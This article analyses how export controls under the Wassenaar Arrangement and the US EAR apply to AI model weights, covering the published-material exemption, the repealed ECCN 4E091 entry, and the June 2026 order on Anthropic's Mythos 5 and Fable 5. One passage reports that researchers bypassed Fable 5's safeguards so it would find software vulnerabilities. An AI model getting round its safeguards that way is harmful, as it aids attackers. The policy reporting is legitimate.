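### What stays controlled after a release

A release exempts only what the developer has released. inno³ notes that under the American rule, private branches, restricted repositories and incomplete versions remain controlled, and the same follows from Wassenaar's definition. If the maker of the winding machine fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its confidential design files, the original weights remain public, but the exemption does not cover the tuned version, which is a new item that nobody outside the company has.

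Publishing a model's weights also does not make the knowledge behind them public. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a profile of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, lists the model's training data and model-specific methods as undisclosed. If governments ever controlled the technology for developing such models, a company in a Wassenaar state could publish its model's weights and still need a licence to email its undisclosed training recipe to a foreign laboratory.

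Technical help also counts as "technology", and it is the easiest of these to overlook. An engineer who explains a model's public manual to a foreign customer is passing on public information. But if the engineer adapts the model to control the customer's three-axis winding machines, using methods the company has never published, that help may be controlled technology even though the customer's original files were all free to download.

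## How the United States has treated published and unpublished weights

In January 2025 the United States went further than the common lists by adding AI model weights to its own control list, except weights that anyone could download. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, made the change in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on dual-use exports. BIS never enforced the new entry and deleted it in November 2026. The exemption for published material is much older and still applies.

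### What "published" means

The EAR govern only items that are "subject to the EAR", and section 734.3(b)(3) lists information and software that are not. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the list covers material that is published or soon will be, the results of fundamental research, educational information and certain patent applications.

The current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats technology or software as "published" once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This is Wassenaar's test with the words "to the public" added, so American exporters don't have to infer them. The examples in § 734.7 include posting on a website open to the public, and an MIT-licensed release on Hugging Face fits that example closely.

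The section also covers some steps before publication. An author may send a manuscript, algorithm or "computer-readable dataset" to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. British guidance requires a licence for the same step when the work is controlled. Weights could plausibly count as such a dataset. But the provision does not cover a company that sends unreleased weights to a commercial tester abroad, because such testers are not among the listed recipients.

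Section 734.8, as given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them. The definition that Berkeley Lab quotes covers science, engineering and mathematics. The American exemption depends largely on openness, whereas Wassenaar's exemption for basic research depends on the purpose of the work. A university that trains a model to design better composite parts and intends to publish it therefore has a good claim under section 734.8 despite its practical aim, but a laboratory that studies a pure question and keeps its weights secret has none. The American rule also covers software, which Wassenaar's research exemption does not.

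Unlike the General Software Note, the American rules treat publication and general sale differently. Published software is not subject to the EAR, while mass-market software is, though it can be exported under a licence exception. Most catch-all controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, so a company selling weights from a web shop could still need a licence to supply a particular dangerous customer. Those controls would not apply if the company had posted the same weights for anyone to copy. EU law probably doesn't give open developers this protection from its own catch-all controls.

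### Two carve-outs

The United States still controls some published files. Wassenaar's public-domain exemption covers encryption software without conditions, but section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets further conditions. BIS explains in a note to the encryption entry that it controls such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. In the 2010 regulations, this meant that a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a CD-ROM was.

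Section 734.7(c) does the same for software or technology used to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone has posted online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer.

So a single government can narrow the exemption without asking the other participating states. These carve-outs are small, but their reasoning would extend easily to AI. A machine can use a weights file, like an encryption program or a gun file, without anyone reading it. BIS could argue more convincingly that weights are functional than that source code is, because programmers do read source code.

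### The entry for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, an entry on the American export control list. The entry covered the "parameters" (every value learned in training) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The letter E marks it as a technology control, although the rule's introduction describes AI models as software programs. BIS apparently regarded the program as software and its weights as technology.

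Exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial elsewhere. A licence exception removed the need to apply for many transfers to companies from those 18 places. The rule also reached closed weights that foreign developers had trained on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

A technical note explained how to count operations. In a simple model with N parameters, processing one piece of training data takes about 2N operations forward through the network and 4N backward to adjust the weights, or 6N in all. Training on D pieces therefore takes about 6ND operations. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, would need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

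Developers had to count the operations used for fine-tuning but not those used to collect data. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, they also had to count the operations used to generate that data. Unless the other model's weights were published, they had to count the operations used to train it too.

Two notes to the entry then removed much of what the threshold had caught:

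- Note 1 excluded published weights. It also excluded models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher.
- Note 2 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model. That number is the figure to which Note 1 refers.

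The 25% is therefore a share of the computing needed to match the best open model, not of the computing used to train the model someone has fine-tuned. The rule's introduction gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself, which is the operative text, gives 2.5 × 10^25.

Suppose the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and no published method could match it with fewer. The Note 2 figure is then 4 × 10^26, and the allowance for derived models is a quarter of that, or 10^26.

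| Weights | Training operations | Result under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| The published model | 4 × 10^26 | Not controlled, because published |
| A smaller closed model | 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled, because below the Note 2 figure |
| A larger closed model | 5 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| Private fine-tune of the published model | 4 × 10^26 plus 0.6 × 10^26 | Not controlled, because within the allowance |
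| Heavier private fine-tune of the same model | 4 × 10^26 plus 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled |

For some models, it matters whether the allowance for derived models is based on the original model's training or on the Note 2 figure. Suppose a company privately adds 0.9 × 10^26 operations of training to an older published model trained with 3.2 × 10^26. The total is slightly above the Note 2 figure of 4 × 10^26, so the company has to rely on the allowance. A quarter of the older model's training would be 0.8 × 10^26, which is too little. But the allowance is a quarter of the Note 2 figure, or 10^26, so the company needs no licence under the entry.

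Under Note 2, each stronger open release would also remove more closed models from control. The note did not restrict where the published model came from, so a Chinese release could have loosened the American rule. BIS accepted this because nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

### Why BIS spared open weights

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks, since small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves.

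BIS's reasons for excluding published weights mostly reflected its judgement of conditions in January 2025. It wrote that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep watching for new risks from open models. The legal obstacle to controlling them was more durable. Note 1 begins "In accordance with § 734.7", so its exclusion of published weights only repeated a rule that already applied to every entry. To control open weights, BIS would have had to amend section 734.7 as well as delete the note.

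### From non-enforcement to repeal

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Many people took the announcement for the end of 4E091, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, even dates the repeal to Trump's return to office.

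The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that 4E091 was among the deletions. The new rule focuses on the computing power used to train and run models. For example, it requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

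An American company can therefore send closed weights abroad without a licence under 4E091, however much computing was used to train them. It still has to check the other entries, such as the one for software that generates intrusion tools, and the catch-all controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied one of these controls very broadly.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter covered two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at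 short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The government considered the bypass serious. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws and that other public models could also find them.

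Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power fits a worldwide ban well. The second concerns specified countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for the first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations at the time, but Lutnick did not rely on it.

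On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. DW reported that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

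Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, had already asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. One of its grounds was that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The withdrawal of the order a week later left the judge with nothing to vacate, so the case may never produce a ruling on the merits.

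### Did offering the models to everyone publish them?

Harvard Law Review's essay on the order, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because it exempts widely disseminated software. This argument is weak because a hosted model's weights are no more public under the American test than under Wassenaar's. Section 734.7 also covers subscriptions, but only to published information, and Anthropic's customers were paying for a service.

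The essay's main argument, that Anthropic had exported nothing, is much better. A user abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

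Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. But the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously recover source code from it. Commerce could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That might justify controls on those answers, but it is a poor basis for blocking all foreign users from the model.

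The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because they had access to unpublished weights.

### Could such an order reach published weights?

Section 744.22(b) would not cover weights that are already public, because it applies to items subject to the EAR, and published technology and software are not. The extent of the statutory power is less certain, because section 734.7 is only a regulation and Commerce could claim that the statute covers more. But agencies must normally follow their own regulations until they change them.

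BIS can change these rules quickly. It issued both the 2025 and 2026 rules as interim final rules, which took effect before the public had finished commenting. It could add a third carve-out to section 734.7, for weights above some threshold, in the same way.

A developer who plans to release open weights faces more legal risk just before release. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a licence to export them. Sending the weights to foreign testers without a licence would then clearly break the order. It is less clear whether posting them on a public American website would also break it, because section 734.7 lists internet posting as a way of publishing, but posting also gives foreigners access to them. Few companies would risk prosecution to have a court settle the question.

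Once weights are published, even an amended rule could do little more than stop American companies from hosting or exporting them. The June order worked because one company controlled the only way to use the models. The members of Congress pointed to this difference when they asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same capability "remain unrestricted and in public use".

### The dispute over controlling open weights

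Supporters of controls can take much of their case from the 2025 rule. BIS argued there that anyone with a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, and that a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's full abilities permanently. After even one diversion, further copying would be difficult to stop. BIS was writing about stolen closed weights, but the danger is the same if the developer uploads them deliberately. Waiting for proof of harm would also mean acting too late to be useful.

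The practical objection is that American rules bind only some of the world's developers. In 2025 BIS declined to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Chinese developers now release much stronger open models under licences that let anyone share them. If the United States stopped its developers from releasing weights, a foreign attacker would download a Chinese model instead. The objection is weaker when an American model is clearly ahead of every open alternative, because delaying its release would deny attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

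Opponents also warn that companies and researchers abroad build on whatever models they can download, and that if those are Chinese, American developers lose users and influence over how the technology develops. The Export Control Reform Act treats technological leadership as part of national security and requires the government to keep assessing how controls affect it. The Trump administration took this side in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged developers to release open-weight models but left the decision to them.

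Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable control than secret letters. BIS could publish an entry in a temporary category, 0Y521, listing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. But published weights would remain exempt from that entry too, unless BIS also rewrote section 734.7.

American sanctions law bars the president from restricting "informational materials", but that limit does not apply to the EAR. Under the EAR, section 734.7 and the First Amendment protect open weights, and BIS can amend only the former. The best precedents come from encryption cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the court allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

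Weights are harder to defend as speech, because no one reads them to learn someone's ideas. But researchers publish them so that others can study and check their work, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a licence before publication. BIS would probably have its best chance in court with a narrow carve-out like the one for firearm files, covering weights tuned for a specific dangerous task. It would have a much harder time defending a licence requirement for publishing any large general-purpose model.
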